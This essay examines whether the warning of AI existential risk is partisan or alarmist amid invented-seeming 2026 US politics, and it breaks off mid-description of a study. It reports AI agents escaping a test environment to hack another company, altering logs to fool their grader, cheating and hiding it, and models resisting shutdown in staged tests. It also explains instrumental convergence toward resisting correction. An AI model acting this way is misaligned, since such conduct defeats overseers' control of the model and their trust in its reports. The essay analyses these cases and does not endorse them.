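# AI risk as a partisan or alarmist cause, and the record of earlier technology scares

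## The warning about AI and the two charges made against it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over the future. Many researchers take it seriously. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. That May, hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Others in the field regard the idea as speculation, or as a distraction from harm that AI already does.

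The disagreement became a political quarrel in the United States in 2026. In July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, found that a swarm of its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had escaped a closed test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. In September the head of Anthropic, a rival developer, urged the industry to slow down. President Trump replied that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "hoax" and, as Outlook India reported in *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*, accused Democrats of promoting it.

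Two parties, the Republicans (GOP) and the Democrats, hold nearly every national office in the United States. Voters elect a president every four years. Halfway through the term, they vote in midterm elections for the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, often to reward or punish the president. On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers from Trump's Republicans, as Boston 25 News reported in *Election 2026* (2026). Trump can still veto the bills they pass.

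His reply in September mixed two charges: partisanship, which is about who believes the warning and why, and alarmism, which is about whether the belief goes further than its evidence. A reader needs to know the argument for the warning to judge either charge.

### The argument in outline

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the case for existential risk from AI using the writings of Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and others. A shortened version has four steps.

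1. AI systems may come to exceed people at most tasks. One route is the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965: a system good enough at designing AI improves itself, the improved version is better still at designing AI, and so on. Slower progress could arrive at the same place.
2. Such a system's goals may not be the ones its makers intended. A "goal" here is only the outcome toward which the system's behaviour tends, and implies no feelings. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat.
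3. A capable system has reasons to resist correction. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, keeps its present goal and gains more resources. Bostrom's name for this is instrumental convergence. No fear of death comes into it: shutting the system down, or rewriting its goal, would simply get in the way of whatever it is doing.
4. The result may be irreversible. A system that plans better than people could foresee their attempts to regain control and block them. Engineers usually learn from their failures, and here a single failure might leave nobody in a position to try again.

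Parts of this are no longer purely hypothetical. In OpenAI's tests, some tasks were impossible without cheating, and some agents cheated and tried to hide it, a small case of systems doing something other than what their makers wanted. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that, in certain staged situations, its own and other companies' models disobeyed direct commands to avoid being shut down or replaced. Neither episode came close to an irreversible loss of control, although OpenAI worked out only afterwards what its agents had done.

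Each step depends on the ones before it, so the chances multiply. Somebody who gives each of the four steps an even chance, supposing the earlier ones true, ends at about 6% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). A critic can answer the whole argument by showing that one step is close to impossible, but not by showing only that every step is doubtful, because a 6% chance of extinction would still be an enormous danger.

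The main critics dispute different steps in the chain. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then an executive at Meta, doubted the more futuristic forecasts of AI's abilities, and therefore step 1. Some researchers in 2023 dismissed the whole subject as science fiction because they were confident that human-level AI was a long way off. That confidence became harder to share in the summer of 2026, when progress far exceeded the expectations of researchers at the leading laboratories, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). The economist Robin Hanson questions how quickly an AI system could pull ahead of everyone else. He argues that it would have to become vastly better at improving software than the rest of the world combined, which he finds implausible. If he is right, step 4 is weaker, because a slower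 rise would give people more time to correct mistakes.

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, denies step 2. She told the newspaper El País in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values, such as the wrongness of killing everybody. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of the field, denies step 3, arguing that a machine will have no drive to preserve itself unless somebody programs one in. The reply is that nobody needs to, because staying switched on helps with nearly any goal. Anthropic's staged tests give that reply some support, though behaviour in a contrived situation is a weak guide to behaviour in a real one. Swoboda and colleagues use the name Checkpoints for Intervention for an argument against step 4, which is that people would have many chances to notice and step in on the way to a catastrophe.

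Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the AI industry, makes a different complaint, that talk of extinction is a diversion spread by people who invest heavily in AI. She could be right or wrong about this whether or not the four steps hold.

AI could also cause extinction without step 2 or step 3, because a malicious person could use a perfectly obedient system to design a pathogen. In 2022, researchers showed how easily AI can be misused when they reversed the aim of a system for finding medicines and it generated thousands of potential chemical weapons. Mitchell's and LeCun's objections don't rule out this danger. But the literature focuses more on systems that act against their makers, and most of the critics have those systems in mind.

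People on both sides use terms loosely, which makes the debate harder to follow. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Yoshua Bengio, who gives the warning, uses "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, and that Aidan Gomez, an AI executive who objects to the focus on it, does the same with "existential threats" and "long-term risks". Swoboda's group proposes keeping "existential" for extinction alone, while the philosopher Toby Ord and others also apply it to a permanent collapse or an inescapable dystopia. The wider sense probably fits the argument better, since step 4 is about control, which people could lose for good while staying alive.

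### Partisan and alarmist

Suppose a town lies below a dam, and one party campaigns on the claim that the dam is weakening. Only that party's voters believe it, mostly because their leaders told them to. Their belief is partisan, but it isn't alarmist, because an engineers' report that hardly any of them have read documents a widening crack. If instead everyone in the town, whatever their party, feared the dam after watching a disaster film, while inspectors found the wall sound year after year, their fear would be alarmist but not partisan.

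The charge of partisanship still has some force. Most people cannot inspect a dam or an AI system and have to rely on what others tell them, so the speaker's motives matter. A warning multiplies the odds that a danger is real by the chance that the speaker would give the warning if the danger were real, divided by the chance that he would give it if it were not. For a politician who would sound the alarm in either case, that ratio is 1, so the warning neither raises nor lowers the odds. Proving that a warning is partisan therefore removes a reason to believe it but does not give a reason to disbelieve it, which in the case of AI has to be an objection to one of the four steps. The same reasoning applies to a politician who would dismiss the warning whatever the evidence.

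An issue is politicised when people contest it politically, whether or not they divide by party. It is polarised by party only when supporters of different parties hold clearly different views about it. The events of September 2026 clearly show that AI risk is politicised in the United States, but politicians in Washington did not divide cleanly by party. While Trump rejected new rules, John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working with Democrats on a bill against the most catastrophic risks of AI, the Los Angeles Times reported. In any case, polarisation by party concerns voters' views, and what politicians do is poor evidence of those.

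A warning is alarmist when it claims more danger than the evidence available at the time supports. Later events alone cannot settle whether it was alarmist, because the danger may fail to arrive after a careful warning or arrive after a wild guess. A false alarm is a warning of a danger that did not exist. If engineers drain the reservoir behind a cracked dam and the wall holds, the warning was not a false alarm, because the danger was real and they averted it.

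People can make the charge of alarmism without mentioning party. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has described the risks of AI as overblown, and he and Trump agreed in a phone call that there was too much alarmism about it, according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, made the most common version of the charge when he told reporters that "we've all seen this movie before" and that the hoax was the claim that everybody would be dead in ten years, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*.

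The best-known warnings of that month did not claim this. Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher whose resignation set off much of the alarm, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and called the risk from existing models low. Someone who gives a figure like 10% still thinks people will probably survive. Johnson denied a certainty that neither man had claimed. To show that Hubinger is alarmist, Johnson would have to argue that one chance in ten is too high, and for that he would have to return to the four steps.

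### Extinction, jobs, data centres and chatbots

Extinction is only one of the dangers people see in AI. Many worry about work. Mills reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) that younger union members in Michigan told Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser who works with Democratic candidates, that they feared for the careers they were just beginning. Others worry about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. Neighbours object to their effects on electricity bills, water supplies and the environment, and opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November 2026. Still others worry about harm to the people who use chatbots and similar products, including false information, biased answers, loss of privacy and damage to children.

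These worries can be entirely separate, since a data centre may push up the price of electricity while running only a spreadsheet assistant, and a system capable of escaping human control might run in a building that no neighbour objects to. The remedies also differ, because nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. Mills reported that Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, took the view after the midterms that existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but would be inadequate for existential risk.

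Politicians and journalists still merge objections to data centres with fears of AI taking over. Trump treated the two as part of the same campaign, according to Outlook India. After the midterms, International Business Times reported in *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll had called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes the NBC result as being about "AI data centers". The first wording could include any concern about AI, while the second covers only the buildings. The figure doesn't show how many voters had extinction in mind under either wording.

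Researchers sometimes merge the worries on purpose. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a study of voters in the United States and Britain, measures "AI risk perception" as the average of four answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements concern mass unemployment, losing control over our lives as AI takes over decisions, accidental escalation in war, and existential threats to humanity. The average among 1,800 Americans was 5.15. A person who answers 7, 7, 5 and 2 scores 5.25, slightly above that average, but disagrees that AI could threaten humanity's existence. The researchers averaged the answers because people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others (a reliability of 0.82, where 1 would mean perfect consistency). The score therefore suits a study of general unease, but it can't be used to find out who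 believes the four-step argument.

People's worries about AI do seem to be connected. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that in the network's November 2026 exit poll, voters who thought AI does more harm than good opposed a data centre in their community, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. Perhaps a single distrust of the technology, or of the companies behind it, causes several complaints.

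A judgement about one fear does not settle whether another is justified. Reason, a libertarian magazine, calls the backlash against data centres a "moral panic", meaning a wave of public fear out of proportion to the threat. If the magazine is right, the fear of data centres is alarmist, but that does not weaken the argument that AI could cause human extinction.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey around an event at Harvard University, uses the exact words of the 2023 statement, as YouGov had done in a national poll that July. The question is therefore about extinction specifically, rather than jobs, electricity bills or chatbots. But respondents say only whether reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, and a person who puts that risk at 1% can say yes as readily as one who puts it at 50%.

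## The view that the alarm serves companies and political factions

Many people who dismiss the warning first point to who is giving it. Some of the loudest calls for regulation come from the companies that build the most powerful AI systems, and those companies might profit from the rules they ask for. Since at least 2023, critics have accused AI companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape rules to their own advantage.

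That June, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI start-ups, made the accusation with a phrase from economics, "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists campaigned for the American ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the ban because it closed their lawful competitors. The two groups did not need to conspire. In Andreessen's analogy, the Baptists were sincere believers in AI catastrophe, and the bootleggers were heads of AI companies, who would earn more if government licences kept out start-ups and open-source models (models that anyone can download and run). He thought the bootleggers usually get what they want.

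That October, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's main AI research team, made a narrower charge. He said some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source models and were stirring up fear of human extinction to get laws that would cripple those models.

Andreessen's version is harder to answer than an accusation of lying because it allows that most of the people who give the warning mean it. It also fits a theory that the economist George Stigler put forward some fifty years ago. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes his argument that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation that governs them.

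### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025, David Sacks, another venture capitalist and then the White House adviser in charge of AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. According to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, Sacks has also blamed the alarm on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that he says is well funded and includes veterans of the Biden administration. "Doomer" is a usually dismissive word for someone who thinks AI catastrophe is likely.

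Part of this charge concerns donors. *Follow the Power*, a newsletter article by Amuse on X that defends Sacks, focuses on Jaan Tallinn, an investor who led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic in May 2021. In 2025, a fund associated with him recommended grants of $516,000 to Encode AI, which helped shape California's AI legislation, and more than $2 million to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts and warns about advanced AI. Tallinn was therefore an early backer of Anthropic and also funds groups that want government to regulate its industry. *Follow the Power* concedes that no document shows him directing what anybody posted.

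The other part concerns evaluators, the outside experts who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour. METR, a non-profit evaluator that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that some of METR's money comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Her brother Dario is Anthropic's chief executive. The magazine also reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

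### Eight days in September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at every mental task. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, not fake. Coxon said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

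Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan" for making a superintelligence behave as intended.

Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on Saturday 12 September. He gave two reasons for acting now. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of agents could do without instructions. A more capable swarm, he warned, might within six to twelve months take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his remedies:

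1. AI companies give outside evaluators permanent access to their work, much like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei proposed slowing down, not stopping, and hoped this would allow "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of ability. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, backed the proposal the same day.

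On Sunday, during a visit to Ireland, Trump called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force. On Monday 14 September he posted about AI several times on Truth Social. The Daily Beast's *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own* reproduces a post in which he mocked Amodei for "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" and wrote of "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" that pleased only China. In the post that called AI doom a hoax, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", as *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reported. In a third post he wrote that the people warning about AI had earlier warned about climate change. According to Hindustan Times' *'Will be bigger than internet'*, he added that the public would soon find out they were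 "working for people" who did not have the country's interests in mind, but he did not say who those people were.

Sacks had left his White House post in May but still co-chaired the president's council of technology advisers. He and his co-hosts on the podcast *All-In* had already suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) tied to the election season and to the growing threat from open-source AI. He then addressed the companies in a post on X, which Asianet Newsable printed in full. "I don't see what you see in the lab," he wrote, adding that he supported a decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough. But he told them to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission, that they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", or that METR was independent when it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and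 staff".

He told a television reporter, "I think this is becoming a panic." He added that it was election season and political actors had an incentive to "amplify the fear", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He told a Politico event on Wednesday 16 September that this was a familiar "fear-mongering playbook" and that no new regulation was needed because developers would be liable if something went wrong, Mint reported.

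Trump and Sacks were on the same side, but their arguments conflict. Trump wrote that regulation would bankrupt the AI companies, in which case they are not seeking it for profit. The capture charge requires that regulation would enrich them, and Trump's question would then have Stigler's easy answer, that industries seek regulation because they benefit from it.

### Who would gain from a licence

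The capture charge can be tested by looking at which rules a company asks for. Suppose a law makes every AI developer spend $20 million a year on testing and audits. That is 0.1 per cent of sales for a company with sales of $20 billion, and half of sales for a start-up with sales of $40 million. The large company might gladly pay that much to have such a law. The American Conservative makes this point when it predicts that Amodei's rules would "strangle new companies in the cradle".

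The rules that Anthropic proposed in June 2026, by contrast, would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Outside testers would examine these models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the rules to aircraft certification. Anthropic would have to pay for compliance from the first day. The start-up with $40 million in sales would pay nothing unless it trained a model above the threshold, which is very unlikely.

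That weakens Andreessen's point about start-ups more than Ng's about open-source models. A challenger would come under the rules at about the time it became a serious rival. A company that gives its models away would also have a problem that Anthropic does not, because it cannot recall a model people have already downloaded. Since computing power gets cheaper, a fixed threshold would cover smaller companies every year unless legislators kept raising it.

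The American Conservative gives an example of how open models can be useful. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack, it could not get help from Anthropic's models because their safeguards restrict questions about hacking, so it used GLM, a Chinese open-source model. Rules that drove such models off the market would remove both a competitor of Anthropic and a tool for defenders.

A company trying to capture its regulator would normally also want a single federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and protection from lawsuits in return for obeying it. Amodei rejected both in a second essay on 30 November. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as writing that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability", and that states should be free in most areas to go further than federal law. Sacks had complained in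 September of an approval process that "supersedes product liability". Amodei may have had that complaint in mind, but he is now publicly committed to keeping companies liable even when they comply.

The charge is much stronger when applied to the request to coordinate. Competitors who agree to produce less can usually charge more, and American antitrust law forbids such agreements for that reason. The American Conservative argues that leading AI companies lose money because each must outspend the others, so an agreed slowdown would let all of them cut their spending without fear of falling behind. It compares embedded evaluators to the published prices that nineteenth-century railway companies lobbied for, which stopped cartel members from secretly undercutting each other.

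The comparison is a good one, but it doesn't distinguish a safety agreement from a cartel, because any group that agrees to go slower needs a way to detect cheating, whether its aim is profit or safety. The legal obstacle is also real. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat such an agreement as a restriction of output, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Sacks is right that a company can slow down alone without anyone's permission, but to slow down together with its rivals it needs either permission or a willingness to take considerable legal risk.

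Anthropic has since slowed down slightly on its own. It postponed the main training of its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new leading model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days. The wording of that rule would be better evidence of capture than anyone's speeches. If it bound only the company in front, rivals would gain up to three months on that company with each new model. Binding every company equally would tend to keep them in their present order, which suits whoever leads.

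These are modest sacrifices. A delay postpones spending as well as income, and Anthropic released new models in the same month. It also sold shares to the public for the first time, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The conservative site describes the whole plan as self-interest and quotes a joke that the essay should have been titled "We Must Regulate My Competition".

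Not all large AI companies have asked for licensing, though one would expect them to if it simply benefited them. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, have financed a political fund that fights strict state AI laws. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that nearly all of these companies use, has opposed Amodei all year on China and open-source AI. Amodei wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would take customers away from Nvidia.

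A defender of the capture theory can reply that different companies profit from different rules, and that Anthropic, with its reputation for caution, has the most to gain from strict ones. This is plausible, but the theory then applies equally to companies that pay to keep rules weak, since they are also shaping regulation to their own advantage.

### Employees who gave something up

Company strategy does not explain Coxon's alarm very well. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any shares in the company. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still had shares in OpenAI, but he had just accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, which was unlikely to raise their price.

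Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group, called Coxon's resignation the apparent start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to win support for Democrats, according to Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026). Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" it, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). Thayer and Sacks had some basis for suspicion. The Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before Coxon posted, and three professional campaigners on AI risk shared the post within 15 minutes. In 2022 Coxon had accepted a $20,000 scholarship from a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who is also an Anthropic investor.

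When a Fox News presenter asked whether he had worked with any third parties, Coxon answered, "Not at all." The timing shows that he had talked to a newspaper first, which people who resign in protest often do. The quick sharing of his post could mean that campaigners knew it was coming, or only that people who follow the subject closely noticed something dramatic. Townhall itself says that none of this necessarily disproves his claims.

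Amuse on X makes the better criticism that Coxon revealed nothing. Asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said, "No, not yet." He had no hidden document or accident to report, only a forecast that competition would push companies to skip safety checks. His resignation is good evidence that he believes the forecast, but much weaker evidence that it is right.

Hubinger's reply is in some ways stronger evidence against the view that the alarm is marketing, although he kept his job. An executive who wanted to make his employer look impressive might well exaggerate the power of its products, but he would be unlikely to add, as the company prepared to go public, that it had no plan for controlling those products.

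### The partisan version

The claim that the alarm serves the Democrats is weaker than the claim that it serves companies. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, replied in June 2026 that concern about AI is not confined to the left. Musk, who spent heavily to elect Trump in 2024, backed Amodei's essay within hours.

The dates don't fit this view well either. Amodei asked the Senate for testing and regulation in 2023, as The American Conservative acknowledges, and he published his second essay almost four weeks after the midterms. Sacks may be right that politicians amplified the fear because an election was near, since politicians generally amplify whatever helps them. That can explain why so many people were talking about the warning in September, but not why Amodei had been giving it for three years.

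The essay appeared in November as Democrats prepared to take over Congress, where a bill had become more likely to pass, as Stanton (2026) observed in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Amodei may well have timed it to use this political opportunity, but someone who sincerely wanted a law would choose the same moment as someone who wanted one for profit.

### Motive and truth

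A speaker's motive bears only on how far to trust his word. Suppose a roofer who makes his living from repairs says that your roof is about to collapse, and then shows you a beam that has rotted through. His income no longer matters, because you can check the wood yourself with a screwdriver. He has moved from testimony to an argument, and whether its premises are true doesn't depend on who states them.

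The four-step argument for existential risk can mostly be judged without considering who benefits from it. Anybody can ask whether a system with almost any goal has reasons to avoid being switched off, and the answer doesn't depend on whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, owns shares in the company. Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, said in a statement printed by Truthout that she doesn't trust what "self-interested billionaires" say, but does take seriously that what they are building is dangerous. She wants stricter rules than they do.

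Some of the evidence is testimony, though, and here motives matter a great deal. Only a company's staff know how its unreleased models behave, as Sacks admitted when he wrote that he could not see into the lab. If a company that profits from fear would warn the public 90% of the time when the danger is real and 60% of the time when it is not, its warning should raise a person's estimate that the danger is real from 10% to only about 14%. If an employee would resign and give up shares 3% of the time when the danger is real and 1% of the time when it is not, the resignation should raise the same estimate from 10% to 25%. These figures are invented, but in general a warning that requires a sacrifice is stronger evidence, because fewer people would give it without cause.

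A second resignation of the same kind would raise the figure from 25% to 50% if the two employees had made up their minds separately. If they had read the same essays and talked to the same colleagues, the figure should barely change. The donor network matters most for this question of independence. Tallinn was funding research on existential risk years before Anthropic existed, so he most likely made both his grants and his investment because he was worried, and did not invent the fear to raise the value of his shares. But this also means that when five groups share the same donors and reading list, their agreement is closer to one independent opinion than to five.

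Evaluators should therefore be independent of the companies and of the people who finance both sides. Sacks has a fair point about METR, and one could make a similar point about Accenture, which depends on Anthropic for a very large fee. These objections are a reason to find better evaluators. Amodei's proposal would allow a government agency to do the testing, which would answer the objection to METR, but Sacks opposes new regulation.

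The people who make this accusation also have financial interests in AI. Sacks co-founded an investment firm, and his biography there lists an investment in SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Trump's financial disclosures for 2026 show millions of dollars in purchases of shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and other companies with AI projects, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. Andreessen's firm owns stakes in start-ups that strict rules might burden, and Huang's company, Nvidia, sells AI chips. If a financial interest were enough to refute a claim, it would also refute the claim that AI is safe.

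The evidence that remains after discounting for commercial and political motives is the evidence opponents agree on. The American Conservative argues that Amodei is building a cartel and disagrees with him about who should write the rules, but it describes the July attack much as he does. It adds that the agents altered records of what they had done to fool the program grading them.

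## The view that talk of extinction promotes AI and hides present harm

David Sacks fears that Anthropic and OpenAI will get excessive rules written in their own favor. Critics on the left also distrust these companies but fear nearly the opposite, that the companies will escape responsibility for the products they already sell while people discuss human extinction. Many of these critics come from AI ethics, a field that studies harms such as software that rejects job applicants by race, intrusive surveillance, and poor treatment of the workers who prepare AI's training data.

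Timnit Gebru, the best known of them, left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. She and her co-authors had warned that such models were costly, bad for the environment and prone to promote racism, according to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026). In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says the heads of AI companies should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems" but are instead "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent", and lobbying to police themselves so that existing laws can't hold them liable.

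### Fear as advertising

A company that warns its product might end the world is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that when insiders talk about extinction, they mean that their own work matters more than anything else and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the milder claim that a warning can double as a sales pitch, which could be true even if nobody intended it.

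*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists several ways a company can gain from talk of existential risk. Such talk makes its technology seem sophisticated, attracts recruits who want important work, and encourages investors. It also draws regulators' attention towards systems that do not exist yet and away from awkward questions about copyright and surveillance. News organisations benefit too, because frightening stories attract readers. Academics can therefore promote the companies without meaning to.

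Gary Marcus thinks governments believed the hype too. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he writes that people who insisted human-level AI was near mostly wanted to slow the industry down, but gave it "essentially free publicity". He thinks the hype helped convince the White House that these models were critical to national survival. It may also explain why Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, was so aggressive when Amodei resisted the use of Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and for drones that no human controls. Hegseth then signed a contract with Altman instead.

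Still, warning of extinction would be an unusual way to promote a product. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives typically played down the dangers of their products. A warning makes a product look unsafe as well as powerful, and the audience may care more about the danger. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, asks whether the apocalyptic story is a "massive marketing scheme", and on the same page describes the November midterms as a "crushing blow" to Silicon Valley. If the story was marketing, it did not win over voters. Seymour could answer that it was aimed at investors, who may well react differently.

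Swoboda and colleagues cite a nearly eightfold rise in funding for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was also growing. They found no evidence that the talk caused the rise. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both, since it attracted investors and alarmed people.

Gebru's own version is hard to test because it fits whether or not the companies sell shares, so neither outcome supports it. She told Duran that company heads were "amping up this rhetoric" because of coming share sales and defence contracts, and then that they were using it as an excuse not to sell shares.

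Her claim that the systems are faulty matters more, because it challenges the argument for existential risk itself. If AI is much weaker than its makers say, it will not soon exceed people at most tasks. But an unreliable system can still be dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were unreliable in that they did something nobody had asked for, yet they were capable enough to break into another company. Marcus, who also considers today's models unreliable, fears that armies will use them anyway and that many people will die. The faults critics find also make it easier to believe that AI systems may not do what their makers intend.

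Some people with no products to sell think the company heads mean what they say. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose founder and president wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026), he grants that there are reasons to be cynical about the company heads but considers their fear of losing control sincere. This counts against Seymour's reading but not Serazio's, because a sincere warning can still help sell a product.

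### The beliefs of a narrow group

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres also object to the worldview behind the warnings. In 2023 they coined the label TESCREAL, which stands for "Transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalist ideology, Effective Altruism, and Longtermism", according to *TESCREAL*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded. These overlapping movements have high hopes for technology or a strong concern for the far future. Gebru and Torres trace the ideas behind the pursuit of human-level AI back to eugenics.

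Gebru thinks the movements' rich supporters are sending a coded message that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anybody else does. She told Duran that she asked Elon Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk, and that he answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, explains this preference in a 2023 essay that Bristow and colleagues quote. She argues that AI will probably not hurt the rich and powerful "unless everyone else on the planet" is hurt first. On this view, rich people need not worry that a program will refuse them a loan or misidentify them to the police, so only an AI disaster that affects everyone could harm them.

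She may be right about why these men worry about extinction and not about loans. That is a good reason to let other people help set priorities, but it doesn't make extinction any less likely. Bristow and colleagues add that valuable and objectionable ideas often occur together, and that the critics who use the label admit they don't know how many AI developers hold those beliefs.

Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* quotes Bender's more recent complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Her complaint is that reporters treat people inside the industry as authorities, whether they promise wonders or predict doom, and put critics in a "sceptics box". The criticism is fair, because people who train AI models have special knowledge of how the models behave, but a forecast of extinction also depends on how governments, markets and armies will respond,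 where they have no special expertise.

### What readers of doomsday headlines think of present harm

The charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harm is a claim about cause and effect, so researchers can test it. For it to be true, warnings that AI could cause extinction must either make people care less about the harm AI does now, or lead legislators, funders and other institutions to do less about that harm, whatever the public feels.

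Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about the public. They cite a 2023 article by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna as a source of the charge. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, whom they recruited through the survey platform Prolific and balanced for ideology and gender:

- Study 1, on 1 February, had 3,000 participants in the United States.
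- Study 2, on 21 May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.
- Study 3, on 13 June, had 4,800 in the United States.

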